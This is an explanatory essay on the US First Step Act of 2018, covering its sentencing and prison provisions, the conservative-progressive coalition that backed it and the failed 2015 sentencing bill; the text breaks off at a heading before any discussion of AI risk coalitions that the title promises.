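# The left-right coalition behind the First Step Act of 2018, and what it teaches AI risk coalitions

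## What the First Step Act changed and who backed it

The First Step Act of 2018 is a US federal law that shortened some criminal sentences and gave many federal prisoners a way to leave prison earlier. The Senate passed it 87 to 12 on 18 December 2018, the House passed it 358 to 36 two days later, and President Donald Trump signed it on 21 December. Only Republicans voted against it, even though their party controlled both chambers and a Republican president supported the bill. Its supporters outside Congress included the American Civil Liberties Union and the political network of the billionaire Koch brothers, which opposed each other on most other national issues.

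### Federal prison before the Act

Each American state runs its own prisons, and the federal Bureau of Prisons runs a separate system for people convicted in federal court. Shon Hopwood (2019) writes in *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System* that federal sentences are harsh even by the standards of most states. Hopwood is a legal scholar who served ten years in federal prison for armed bank robbery. He informally advised the White House on the Act and sat on the board of one of the groups that lobbied for it.

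Federal sentencing became harsher in the 1980s. In 1984 Congress abolished federal parole, under which a board could release a prisoner partway through a sentence, and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges. After that, a person sentenced to ten years in federal prison served close to ten years, less a few weeks a year for good behaviour. Two years later the basketball star Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose, and Congress responded with a batch of mandatory minimums for drug crimes. A mandatory minimum is the shortest prison term a judge can impose for an offence, whatever the circumstances. It gives prosecutors much of the power over sentencing, because they choose the charge and the charge determines the minimum, which a judge must impose even if they think the result is absurd.

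Both parties share responsibility for this. A Republican Senate and a Democratic House passed the laws of 1984 and 1986, a Democratic Congress added more mandatory minimum sentences in 1994, and a Republican Congress then made it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions or sue over their treatment. The federal prison population grew by a factor of about seven and a half, from 24,640 in 1980 to 185,617 in 2017, according to the Bureau of Prisons figures that Hopwood cites.

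The federal system still holds only a small share of American prisoners. Barack Obama put the total number of people behind bars at about 2.2 million in 2017, counting local jails as well as prisons, which makes the federal share roughly 8 percent. The First Step Act gave the Bureau of Prisons no power over anyone serving a state sentence, so even the most generous version of the law would not have helped the other 92 percent.

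With parole gone, Congress had two ways to reduce the time people spend in federal prison. Sentencing reform, or front-end reform, shortens the sentences courts impose. Prison reform, or back-end reform, leaves sentences alone and changes conditions, programmes and release for people in prison. Either kind can be retroactive, applying to people already serving their sentences, or can apply only to future cases. The First Step Act contains both kinds, but only some of its provisions are retroactive.

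### Getting out of prison sooner

The Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) describes three main parts of the law: a new system for assessing prisoners, changes to sentences, and a renewal of the Second Chance Act of 2007, which funds help for people returning from prison.

The longest part of the *First Step Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) sets up a system for assessing prisoners. It gave the Attorney General 210 days to develop a method for classifying every federal prisoner's risk of committing new crimes after release as minimum, low, medium or high. The Bureau of Prisons must then match each prisoner with programmes such as drug treatment, job training or academic classes, and reassess participants at least once a year. Congress authorized $75 million a year for this from 2019 to 2023, but an authorization only permits later spending, so Congress still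 had to appropriate the money.

Prisoners receive ten days of earned-time credit for every thirty days of successful participation, or fifteen days if they hold a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments in a row. At the higher rate, a year of participation earns about half a year of credit. The credit mostly changes where a person serves the sentence. Once a prisoner's credits equal the time remaining, and the risk rating is low enough, the Bureau has to move that prisoner to a halfway house or to home confinement with electronic monitoring. Up to twelve months of credit can instead bring forward the start of supervised release, the period of supervision that follows many federal prison terms.

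Medium- and high-risk prisoners get priority for the programmes that reduce reoffending, but a prisoner ordinarily needs a minimum or low risk rating to spend the credits. Someone with a higher rating must first lower it or persuade the warden to approve an exception. This is meant to give riskier prisoners a reason to change, but it also means that the people with the most to gain from a programme wait longest for the reward.

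Many prisoners cannot earn the credits, because Congress listed 68 categories of conviction that disqualify them. The list includes terrorism, treason, most homicide and sexual abuse, as well as unauthorized work on nuclear material and certain kinds of damage to pipelines. The entries that matter more in practice are trafficking fentanyl above set quantities, leading a heroin or methamphetamine operation, and possessing a gun during a violent or drug trafficking crime. A prisoner under a final deportation order can earn credits but cannot use them. Congress also ordered an independent committee to count the people whom the list excluded, by offence, age, race and sex, and to recommend changes to it.

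The First Step Act also changed good-time credit, which takes days off a sentence for good conduct and covers nearly every federal prisoner with a release date. The maximum stayed at 54 days a year, but prisoners can now earn it for each year of the sentence the court imposed, rather than each year they serve. This increases the total credit because a prisoner who earns time off never serves the last part of the sentence, and so earned nothing on that part under the old rule.

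Take a ten-year sentence, or 3,650 days. Under the old rule the days served plus the days of credit had to add up to the whole sentence, with 54 days of credit for every 365 served:

served + (54/365 × served) = 3,650

That gives about 3,180 days served and 470 days of credit, or 47 for each year of the sentence. Under the new rule, the credit is 10 × 54 = 540 days. The difference is 70 days, which matches the seven extra days a year that Hopwood reports. The gain is modest, but Congress applied it retroactively to crimes going back to November 1987. The new calculation took effect only when the Attorney General issued the risk assessment system, so it freed nobody on the day Trump signed the bill.

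Compassionate release is a judge's power to shorten a sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", such as terminal illness. The power dates from 1984, but for decades only the Bureau of Prisons could ask a judge to use it, and it rarely did. The Marshall Project (2026), a criminal justice news organization, cites a 2013 Justice Department report that found an average of 24 releases a year, roughly 0.01 percent of federal prisoners. The First Step Act kept the standard but let prisoners ask a judge themselves. A prisoner must ask the warden first, and can go to a judge after thirty days or once the Bureau's internal appeals run out. When a prisoner receives a terminal diagnosis, the Bureau must tell the family within 72 hours that they may prepare a request.

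The Act also bars federal officers from using restraints on a prisoner from the time her pregnancy is confirmed until at least twelve weeks after delivery. Officers may make an exception if she is an immediate flight risk or a serious threat of harm, and a health professional may make one for medical safety. Even then, no one may shackle her ankles, legs or waist, cuff her hands behind her back or chain her to another prisoner. Other provisions require the Bureau to place people within 500 driving miles of home where it can, and lower the age at which some older prisoners can move to home detention from 65 to 60.

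### Shorter sentences, mostly for future defendants

The sentencing reform is in four sections, 401 to 404. Congress gave each its own rule about who benefits.

| Section | Old rule | New rule | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401: repeat drug offenders | For the largest drug quantities, at least 20 years after one earlier drug felony and life after two | At least 15 years after one earlier serious felony and 25 years after two | Anyone still awaiting sentence on 21 December 2018 |
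| 402: safety valve | Open to people with no more than one criminal history point | Open to some people with up to four points | People whose conviction came on or after that date |
| 403: gun counts | 25 years for each gun count after the first, even within one case | 25 years only if an earlier gun conviction was already final | Anyone still awaiting sentence on that date |
| 404: crack cocaine | Reductions of 2010 did not reach people already in prison | A judge may apply those reductions to crimes from before 3 August 2010 | People already serving sentences |

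Section 401 narrowed the range of drug convictions that can trigger the longer minimum sentence. Under the old law, any earlier drug felony could do so, however minor or old it was. Now the earlier drug crime counts only if the person served more than a year for it and left prison within fifteen years of the new offence. But the section also added serious violent felonies as triggers, so a defendant with an old robbery conviction and no drug record can face a longer minimum than before the reform.

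The safety valve in section 402 lets a judge sentence certain drug offenders below the mandatory minimum. Eligibility depends partly on criminal history points, which the sentencing guidelines assign for past sentences, with more points for longer ones. Under the new rule, a defendant may have up to four points, not counting those from the most minor offences, but may not have an earlier three-point offence or an earlier violent two-point offence. Section 402 also has a stricter cut-off date than sections 401 and 403. On a plain reading, someone convicted by a jury in October 2018 and sentenced in January 2019 could benefit from those two sections but not from section 402.

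Section 403 dealt with what lawyers call stacking. Federal law adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who has a gun during a violent or drug trafficking crime, and it used to add 25 years for a "second or subsequent conviction". Courts read that phrase to cover a second count in the same trial. So a person with no record could receive the penalty for repeat offenders, and the terms for each count ran one after another.

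The best-known case is that of Weldon Angelos, a first-time drug offender in Utah. An informant reported that Angelos had a gun at two police-arranged drug purchases, and officers found more guns at his home. Prosecutors turned this into three gun counts, which carried 5, 25 and 25 years, according to *Unjust, Cruel, and Even Irrational*, a paper by FreedomWorks, which was a conservative advocacy group. The paper gives his full sentence as 55 years and one day, so all his other convictions together added one day.

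In *U.S. v. Angelos* (2004), Judge Paul Cassell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found the punishment unjust and the law's distinctions irrational. He upheld the law anyway because Congress could plausibly have wanted it as a deterrent. He then imposed the 55-year sentence and recommended that the president grant clemency.

Under section 403, each of Angelos's three gun counts would have carried five years, because he had no final gun conviction when he committed the offences. The counts would still have run one after another, but his minimum for them would have been 15 years, 40 fewer than he faced. The Supreme Court made the same calculation in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) for two armed robbers whose first gun count carried seven years instead of five. Section 403 would reduce Daniel Rutherford's minimum for two counts from 32 years to 14, and Johnnie Carter's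 for three counts from 57 years to 21.

Section 403 did not apply to anyone sentenced before 21 December 2018, including Rutherford and Carter. Carter's total term of 70 years might have been three decades shorter under the new penalties, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Supreme Court held in the same 2026 decision that prisoners in this position cannot use the gap between old and new penalties as grounds for compassionate release.

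Some prisoners fell under more than one exclusion. A prisoner with stacked gun counts got nothing from section 403 and could not earn time credits either, because the gun offence is on the list of 68 excluded offences. Such a prisoner benefited only from the good-time change, which gave seven extra days a year, or just over one year off a 55-year sentence.

Section 404 is the only one of the four that applies to people already serving sentences. Congress had narrowed the gap between crack and powder cocaine penalties in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, but only for people not yet sentenced. Section 404 lets prisoners sentenced before that law ask for the sentence it would have allowed. The Bureau of Prisons, the prosecutor or the judge can also start the process. The judge does not have to agree, and a prisoner who loses after a full review cannot try again.

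### Supporters and opponents

Supporters on the right included the Koch network, a group of advocacy organisations and foundations that the industrialists Charles and David Koch built to promote limited government. The American Conservative Union, which ran the large annual conference of conservative activists called CPAC, also supported the act and was closer to the centre of the Republican party.

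The groups on the left were more varied. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights, while the Brennan Center mainly produces research and legal analysis. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is an umbrella body for more than 200 national organizations, so its endorsement or refusal to endorse carries weight with Democrats. Van Jones, a television commentator and former Obama adviser, helped found #cut50, a much younger campaign to halve the number of people in prison.

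FAMM, which began in 1991 as Families Against Mandatory Minimums, is not clearly on the left or the right. Its members include prisoners and their relatives, and Hopwood sat on its board.

All these organizations wanted federal law to change, but Hopwood cautions that the two sides did not necessarily agree on why the system needed reform or how to carry it out. A libertarian who objects to the cost and reach of government and a civil rights lawyer who objects to racial disparity can sign the same letter, but they may well disagree about which half of a bill to give up.

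The bill's champion in the White House was Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, whose father had served time in federal prison. Doug Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, a New York Democrat, sponsored it in the House. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The First Step Act of 2018 (S.3649)* (2018), a summary of the bill Grassley introduced that November, lists six sponsors from each party, alternating between Republicans and Democrats to emphasize bipartisan support.

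Two Republicans led the opposition. Jeff Sessions, a former federal prosecutor, opposed sentencing reform as a senator from Alabama and then as Trump's Attorney General. He ran the Justice Department from February 2017 to November 2018, most of the period when the bill was being developed. Tom Cotton, a senator from Arkansas, argued that the bill would release dangerous people, and he was one of the twelve senators who voted against it.

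## How conservatives and progressives came to work together, to 2015

Cotton's view of prisons had been the Republican party's view for decades, and by the 1990s most Democrats had adopted it. In the 1992 presidential race, George H. W. Bush campaigned on his record in the drug war, and Bill Clinton flew home to Arkansas to oversee an execution. By 2015, candidates in both parties were talking about how to put fewer people in prison. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, Dagan and Teles (2015) describe this reversal mainly through the conservatives who worked for it. They argue that Republicans had further to move than Democrats. Democrats had become tough on crime mostly because they feared losing elections over it, so they could drop that position once Republicans stopped attacking them. For Republicans, toughness on crime had become part of being a conservative.

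### From prison ministry to Right on Crime

Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, served seven months in federal prison over the Watergate scandal. The scandal led him to become a born-again Christian, and in 1976 he founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners. Other conservatives thought his interest in prisons eccentric, but they could hardly call him a liberal, since he agreed with them about abortion and gay rights. The ministry brought thousands of churchgoers face to face with prisoners, which probably did more to build conservative support for reform than any policy paper could have.

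Pat Nolan turned this goodwill into lobbying. He had led the Republicans in the California Assembly and championed prison building there. Then federal prosecutors charged him after a sting in which FBI agents lobbied for a made-up shrimp-processing company. He took a plea deal and served 25 months. After his release he ran Prison Fellowship's policy work. He began with causes that evangelicals would find hard to refuse, first the religious freedom of prisoners and then the prevention of prison rape. His next campaign, to help people leaving prison, produced the Second Chance Act, which George W. Bush signed in 2008.

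From the mid-2000s Nolan also held occasional lunches for well-known conservatives, several of whom he had known for decades. They included David Keene of the American Conservative Union and Grover Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner who in 1993 had urged Republicans to run on crime now that they could no longer run on the Cold War. Norquist changed his mind partly because of who was asking. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," he told Dagan and Teles.

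The group lacked an example of a conservative government trying its ideas until Texas did so in 2007. The state had added more than 100,000 prison beds between 1987 and 2000, and analysts expected another 14,000 prisoners within five years (*Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, a later version of the story by Dagan and Teles in National Affairs, gives 17,000). Jerry Madden, the Republican who chaired the corrections committee in the Texas House, was new to the subject and said the Speaker had ordered him not to build new prisons. He and a Democratic senator, John Whitmire, persuaded the legislature to revise the probation system and spend about $240 million on addiction treatment and other programmes to reduce reoffending. Governor Rick Perry, who had vetoed an earlier probation bill, citing objections from prosecutors, signed this one.

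Madden then toured other states to talk about it, as did Marc Levin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank. Texas executed more people than any other state, so it was hard to accuse its reformers of being soft on crime. In 2010 the foundation launched Right on Crime, a campaign to persuade conservatives that reducing prison populations was conservative. Nolan recruited well-known politicians to sign its statement of principles, including Newt Gingrich, who had favoured harsh punishment while in Congress, and later Perry and Jeb Bush. When Gingrich ran for president in 2012, none of his Republican rivals used his new position against him, as Dagan and Teles noted in *The Conservative War on Prisons*.

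### The Koch network and the Corpus Christi case

The Kochs came to criminal justice reform through a prosecution of their own company. In September 2000 a federal grand jury indicted Koch Industries, its refining subsidiary and four employees on 97 counts over the handling of benzene, which causes cancer, at a refinery near Corpus Christi, Texas. Prosecutors alleged that the plant's waste streams had contained at least 91 metric tons of uncontrolled benzene in 1995, against a legal limit of 6, and that the company had hidden this from regulators. Most of the charges were dropped before trial. In April 2001 the subsidiary, Koch Petroleum Group, pleaded guilty to one count of concealing information and agreed to pay $20 million, half as a fine and half for environmental projects. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the employees.

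Mark Holden, a Koch Industries lawyer who later became its general counsel, said Charles Koch's interest in criminal justice began with this case. He told the story to the *Wichita Eagle* for a 2014 profile, which Dagan and Teles's *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015) cites. He said the experience made Koch wonder how people without a corporation's money could cope with a federal prosecution. Holden also had a personal reason to care about the issue, because he had worked as a guard in a Massachusetts jail when he was a student.

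This account comes from a company lawyer, more than a decade after the plea, and it portrays a company that admitted concealment as a victim of prosecutors. But the Kochs also gave money to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers for the defence of poor people, who are rarely prosecuted under benzene rules. A businessman who thinks prosecutors treated his company unfairly may sincerely believe they treat other people unfairly too, and still want a law that protects the company. Critics on the left suspected that protecting corporate defendants was the main aim.

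### The progressives and the crack campaign

Progressive groups such as the ACLU and the Open Society Institute, the billionaire George Soros's foundation, already opposed prison growth during the years when Democratic politicians were voting for it. Their largest success in Congress before 2018 was the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010.

The 1986 law had set a mandatory minimum of five years for 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder, and ten years for 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. It therefore took 100 times as much powder as crack to trigger the same minimum, though both are forms of the same drug. About four in five federal crack defendants were Black, so this 100-to-1 ratio became the clearest example of racial disparity in federal sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed treating the two equally in 1995, but Congress and President Clinton rejected the proposal.

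The Justice Roundtable, a Washington coalition convened by Nkechi Taifa of the Open Society network, kept civil rights and legal groups working on the issue. The campaign also had help from the right. Dagan and Teles report that some of the religious groups Nolan had recruited for his early causes continued to support him on crack sentencing. In 2009 Durbin introduced a bill to make the ratio 1 to 1. Sessions, then the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, agreed that 100 to 1 was too high but would not accept 1 to 1. They settled on 28 grams of crack for the five-year minimum and 280 grams for the ten-year minimum, or roughly 18 to 1. The Senate passed the compromise without a recorded vote in March 2010, the House did the same in July, and Obama signed it on 3 August.

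Reformers could see this as a case for compromise or against it. They had won a real reduction, with Sessions as an unlikely partner, by accepting a ratio they thought indefensible. But they had also left out everyone already in prison, who then waited more than eight years for relief under section 404.

Dagan and Teles's own evidence suggests that the left and the right reached agreement less separately than the two scholars describe. In Texas, ACLU activists began working with Republican legislators around 2000. After the Republican victory of 2002, the activists wrote that Republicans could back reforms that Democrats would avoid for fear of looking soft on crime. In Washington, the Open Society Institute managed the left-right coalition behind the Second Chance Act. That coalition had no brand of its own and let members choose which initiatives to join.

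Some of the money for the conservative campaign also came from outside the right. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, paid for advocacy by Nolan and Marc Levin and for many of Madden's speaking trips. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation gave grants to both Nolan's organization and the Texas Public Policy Foundation. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice programme, did not object to her grantees' conservative language: "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." With this money, conservatives who already supported reform could afford to campaign for it, and the funders let them take the credit.

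### Why identity came before evidence

The facts about prisons had been available for years. Newspapers were reporting on the cost of prison growth in the 1980s, and studies showed that most released prisoners soon faced arrest again. Dagan and Teles set out to explain why conservatives ignored such evidence for two decades and then began to accept it. Their theory, which they developed in *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* and in their book *Prison Break* (2016), goes roughly like this:

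1. Politicians receive far more information than they can check. On most subjects they take their cue from people they trust, and in effect ask what people like them believe.
2. When a position becomes a mark of membership in a group, members hear evidence against it as an attack from the other side. More evidence therefore changes little.
3. A respected member of the group can remove the threat by certifying that a good member may hold the new position. Dagan and Teles borrow the name for this, identity vouching, from work on gun control by Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and James Grimmelmann.
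4. The vouching happens in two stages. A few committed people first convert other leaders in private, through friendships, and those leaders then speak to the wider movement in public.
5. Members who feel safe can start to take the evidence seriously. It helps if they do not have to admit a mistake, so the leaders present the change as an old principle that the movement forgot to apply.

Colson and Nolan worked privately to win over conservatives, while Right on Crime did so publicly. They appealed to conservatives' long-standing distrust of government. Conservatives had long seen teachers and welfare officials as bureaucrats who spend other people's money without results, but had not seen police and prison guards that way. Norquist and others now applied the same criticism to them.

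Vouching also needed the right conditions, as a failure in 1999 shows. That year John DiIulio, a political scientist who had defended harsh sentencing five years earlier in a *Wall Street Journal* article called "Let 'Em Rot", wrote in the same newspaper that two million prisoners were enough. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's former Attorney General, called for a review of mandatory minimums for minor drug offenders. Little happened, even though hardly anyone had better conservative credentials than these two men.

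Over the next decade the politics became easier. Violent crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and the public slowly noticed. Clinton had worked so hard to look tough that voters in 1996 trusted him more than his Republican opponent on crime, so the issue helped Republicans less. After September 2001, terrorism replaced it as a political issue. The new generation of Republicans who came into office disliked government spending of every kind and had never campaigned on crime.

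No core group in the Republican coalition stood in the way either. Dagan and Teles use the political scientist David Karol's term "groupless issue" for a subject in which no organized part of a party has a vital stake, so the party takes positions to please voters at large. Prosecutors and prison guards have interest groups, but those groups have less standing in the Republican party than gun owners or evangelical Christians do. A Republican who changed position on sentencing would annoy some sheriffs but would not lose allies across the party, as one who changed position on abortion would.

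From this, Dagan and Teles concluded that similar alliances should work for other causes where both sides can present the goal as a limit on the state, as with surveillance or defence spending. They thought such alliances unlikely where the goal is more regulation, taxes or spending.

### Whether budget pressure explains it better

The usual, simpler explanation at the time was that prisons had become too expensive. States began modest reforms after the recession of 2001 and larger ones after 2008, and in every state that acted, supporters talked about savings. In his Cato Unbound essay *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (2016), Teles lists four causes of the Republican change: falling crime, hostility to government, tight budgets and evangelical interest in redemption. He and Dagan treat budgets as secondary.

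Their best evidence is Texas. The state passed its reform in 2007, before the financial crisis, when it had a budget surplus and could have afforded to build the prisons. Its legislature was raising total spending by about a tenth. In the early 1990s, corrections costs had also jumped without any similar response, and when courts ordered states to relieve crowding, legislators often built more cells. So high prison costs don't lead to fewer prisoners unless someone persuades legislators that the costs are evidence of a bad policy.

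This seems right, but the Texas case is less clear-cut than it looks. A legislature with a surplus can still worry about paying to house thousands more prisoners every year, and the Speaker's order to Madden was about money. *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, a review in Reason, criticizes *Prison Break* for explaining how conservatives changed much better than why, and notes that the reforming legislators themselves gave cost and failure as motives. The review also offers an explanation that has little to do with persuasion, which is that Republican voters increasingly had relatives in prison. Methamphetamine and heroin spread through rural America, and incarceration rose among white people, especially women, while it fell among Black people between 2000 and 2009.

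Heather Schoenfeld, a sociologist who reviewed the book for the Washington Monthly, questions its method. Dagan and Teles mostly interviewed conservatives who had changed their minds, and such people may prefer to remember principle and friendship as their reasons. Her own work on Florida suggested that the new conservative view had spread unevenly among the states. The theory also does little to explain why Cotton and Sessions, who heard the same trusted people, reached a different conclusion.

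The cost explanation is weaker for Congress than for the states. The federal Bureau of Prisons cost about $7 billion in 2015, when federal spending was about $3.7 trillion. A governor who closes a prison can put the money to better use, but a member of Congress who wants to cut federal spending has far bigger targets. Norquist told Dagan and Teles that prison savings were "pennies" next to the cost of benefits such as pensions and health care. He and the Koch network probably had other reasons for backing a federal bill.

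### Whether there was a consensus at all

In *The Consensus Myth in Criminal Justice Reform* (2018), Benjamin Levin, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, accepts that people on both sides wanted change but doubts that they wanted the same change. He separates two criticisms that reformers tend to treat as one.

Levin calls one the "over" frame. In this frame, criminal law is necessary, but there is some correct number of criminal offenses in law and of prisoners, and the United States has exceeded it. People who use the "mass" frame think that criminal law keeps poor and Black communities down, and they would still object if the number of prisoners fell to whatever an economist thought efficient. Levin does not assign either frame to the left or the right, and many progressives use the "over" frame, often because it wins more votes.

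Reformers who think the problem is excess can accept any shorter sentence as progress and seek further cuts later. Those who think the problem is who the system harms may reject a bill that reduces the prison population, because it can still make things worse, for instance by sparing the easiest cases and making everyone else's punishment seem more legitimate. Levin worries that reformers who borrow the "over" argument for tactical reasons end up defending a system they wanted to change.

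Something similar had already happened to justice reinvestment. In 2003, advocates at the Open Society Institute proposed using part of the country's $54 billion in annual prison spending to rebuild schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that most prisoners came from. Pew later became the main funder, and states cut prison growth under its guidance, but they spent most of the savings on probation, treatment and halfway houses. Conservatives liked this version, which sounded like holding a government agency to account. In 2013, a group that included leaders from the ACLU and the Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy organization, criticized how little the states had cut and where the savings had gone.

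Levin is right that the partners disagreed about what was wrong with the criminal justice system. But that did not rule out passing a law together, since a senator's vote counts the same whatever the reason for it. Dagan and Teles had said from the start that liberals and conservatives arrived at similar policies from different beliefs.

Progressives also had a practical reason to put up with the disagreement, since they needed Republican support to reduce the national prison population substantially. Teles counted eight states, plus the District of Columbia, where Democrats had full control in 2016, and calculated that releasing every prisoner there would reduce the national total by only a little over fifteen percent. In Washington, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from January 2015.

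### The alliance in 2015

The partners formalized their cooperation on 19 February 2015 by announcing the Coalition for Public Safety. Its members on the right included Koch Industries, FreedomWorks and Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform. Its members on the left included the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic leadership. The coalition had about $5 million and planned a national campaign to reduce prison populations and reoffending. Holly Harris, a Kentucky Republican, became its executive director. Neera Tanden, who ran the Center for American Progress, said she would keep criticizing the Kochs' agenda but work with them where they agreed.

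Bill Keller described the launch in The Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left*, and disclosed that three of the coalition's four supporting foundations also funded his own organization. By his account, most members wanted to ease mandatory minimums, especially for nonviolent drug offenders, and to send more people with addictions or mental illness to treatment. They also wanted to let prisoners earn earlier release through job training and drug programmes, and to use risk scores to help decide whom to parole. Nearly all wanted to limit the power of police to seize property.

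They agreed on these measures for different reasons, and each wanted other things as well.

| Partner | What it thought was wrong | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prison Fellowship | Prisons treat people as beyond redemption | Humane conditions, fewer people in prison and help after release |
| Koch network and other libertarians | The government makes too much conduct criminal and punishes it too harshly | Narrower criminal laws, shorter drug sentences and limits on prosecutors |
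| Right on Crime and Americans for Tax Reform | Prisons cost a lot and often fail | Cheaper alternatives, judged by results |
| ACLU and Leadership Conference | The system violates rights and falls hardest on Black people | Shorter sentences and less racial disparity |
| #cut50 | The country locks up far too many people | Half as many prisoners within ten years |

Keller also expected the coalition to avoid guns and be cautious about race, though many of its liberal members traced mass incarceration to slavery and segregation. It would also avoid the death penalty, which divided the conservatives, and sex offenders, whom nobody wanted to defend. Conservative members would not support large public spending on poor neighbourhoods, which some progressives considered the only real answer. Even the shared programme would require concessions from both sides. Dagan and Teles write in *Unlikely Allies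 in Prison Reform* that liberals may have to accept electronic monitoring and paternalistic treatment programmes, and conservatives may have to pay much more for parole and rehabilitation.

#cut50 worked more through personalities and public events. Van Jones's co-founders there included Jessica Jackson, who had become a lawyer after her husband went to prison. In March 2015 Jones and Gingrich hosted a large conference on criminal justice reform in Washington, which gave progressives and conservatives a public stage together a month after the coalition's launch.

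Jones's partnership with Holden grew out of the same effort and was odder than his partnership with Gingrich. Jones had advised the Obama White House on green jobs until September 2009, when he resigned under attack from conservative commentators. Phil Kerpen of Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's main political group, had joined the attacks and publicly claimed some of the credit for the resignation.

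Stand Together, the Koch network's charitable organization, published a short account of the partnership a year after the First Step Act passed. According to the account, Jones and Holden had spent years on their disagreements before putting them aside to build a coalition that eventually included the ACLU, Jeffries and the White House. Stand Together quotes Jones as saying, "We started working together to get other people free." But the organization was celebrating its own success, so it credits two men with a coalition that Nolan, the ACLU of Texas, the Open Society Institute and Pew had been building for more than a decade. It also gives no date for the first conversation. The rest of the record better supports the more modest claim that Jones and Holden became useful to each other because each could vouch for the other to a suspicious audience.

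The new allies wanted results quickly. Anthony Romero, who led the ACLU, said at the coalition's launch that it wanted to "get points on the board". Keller thought this eagerness was risky because Congress might pass something weak and move on. There was also a more immediate obstacle in the Senate, where any sentencing bill had to go through the Judiciary Committee. Keller named the committee's new chairman, Chuck Grassley, among the people standing in the way.

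## The mens rea dispute and the failed sentencing bill of 2015 and 2016

Grassley objected to broad cuts in mandatory minimums, so Durbin and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, who wanted those cuts, had to bargain with him and gave up part of their original plan. On 1 October 2015 Grassley introduced the resulting bill, the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act (SRCA). His committee approved it three weeks later, but the full Senate never voted on it. Meanwhile, conservatives were pressing to change the law on mens rea, the guilty state of mind that a prosecutor must prove for a crime. Their demand divided the new left-right alliance and by January 2016 looked like the main threat to the SRCA.

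### Grassley's compromise

The sentencing half of the SRCA was the model for sections 401 to 404 of the First Step Act, and in places it went further. It would have cut the long minimums for repeat drug offenders retroactively. It would also have reduced the minimum for a repeat gun offence from 25 years to 15. For "armed career criminals" (people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes), the minimum would have fallen from 15 years to 10. But the bill would also have created two new mandatory minimums, one of them for interstate domestic violence that ends in a death. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the work on the other half of the bill, which dealt with prison reform.

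The bill made only a modest start on mens rea, directing the government to list federal crimes and the state of mind each one requires.

The committee approved the SRCA by 15 votes to 5 on 22 October. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2015) lists the five opponents as Orrin Hatch of Utah, Jeff Sessions, Ted Cruz, David Vitter and David Perdue. All nine Democrats voted yes, while the Republicans split six to five. Supporters went on citing the vote as proof of consensus, but Republicans controlled the Senate and would decide whether the bill got any further.

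Hatch and Cruz wanted to amend the bill so that nearly every federal crime would have a required state of mind, but the committee's results list no vote on their draft Senate amendment.

### Criminal intent in federal law

Most crimes consist of an act and a state of mind. Laws differ in how demanding the state-of-mind requirement is, and that difference often decides the case. Suppose a factory releases a toxic chemical into a river and prosecutors charge the manager.

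| State of mind in the law | What the prosecutor must prove about the manager |
|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | Nothing about what the manager thought |
| Negligence | A careful manager would have noticed the danger |
| Recklessness | The manager saw a serious risk of a release and ignored it |
| Knowledge | The manager knew the chemical was going into the river |
| Intent | The manager wanted it to go there |
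| Willfulness, in its strictest sense | The manager knew the release was unlawful |

The last row is unusual because ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. A prosecutor has to prove that a defendant intended to commit fraud, but not that the defendant knew fraud was a crime. Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as a kind of knowledge. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of the telecoms company WorldCom, testified that he knew nothing of its accounting fraud, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the jury could have found that he had avoided finding out.

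Many federal statutes specify no state of mind, or specify one for only part of the offence. Courts then usually read in whatever state of mind is necessary to separate wrongful from innocent conduct. Normally this means the defendant must have known the facts that made the conduct a crime. Caldwell (2016), in *Statement of Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell*, cites the Supreme Court's principle behind this practice, that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal".

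This method leaves much doubt. For example, the statute against sending threats across state lines does not specify what state of mind it requires. For years some federal appeals courts asked whether the speaker meant a threat, while others asked whether a reasonable person would hear one. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the speaker's own state of mind matters and that negligence is not enough. But it did not settle which higher state of mind a prosecutor must prove, as Brookings' *Over-criminalization and mens rea reform* explains, and Justice Samuel Alito complained that lawyers and judges still needed to know.

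Courts also make an exception for some offences against public health and safety. For more than a century, for instance, they have upheld convictions for selling contaminated food without proof that the seller knew about the contamination. The idea is that the producer can best prevent the harm and should bear the burden of doing so.

Nobody knows how many federal criminal laws don't mention intent, because there is no full list of federal crimes. A study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted nearly 4,500 crimes at the end of 2007, and Congress added more than 400 over the next six years. Breaking a federal regulation can also be a crime. The usual estimate is that 300,000 regulations carry criminal penalties, but that figure comes from a 1991 law review article.

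### The two bills of November 2015

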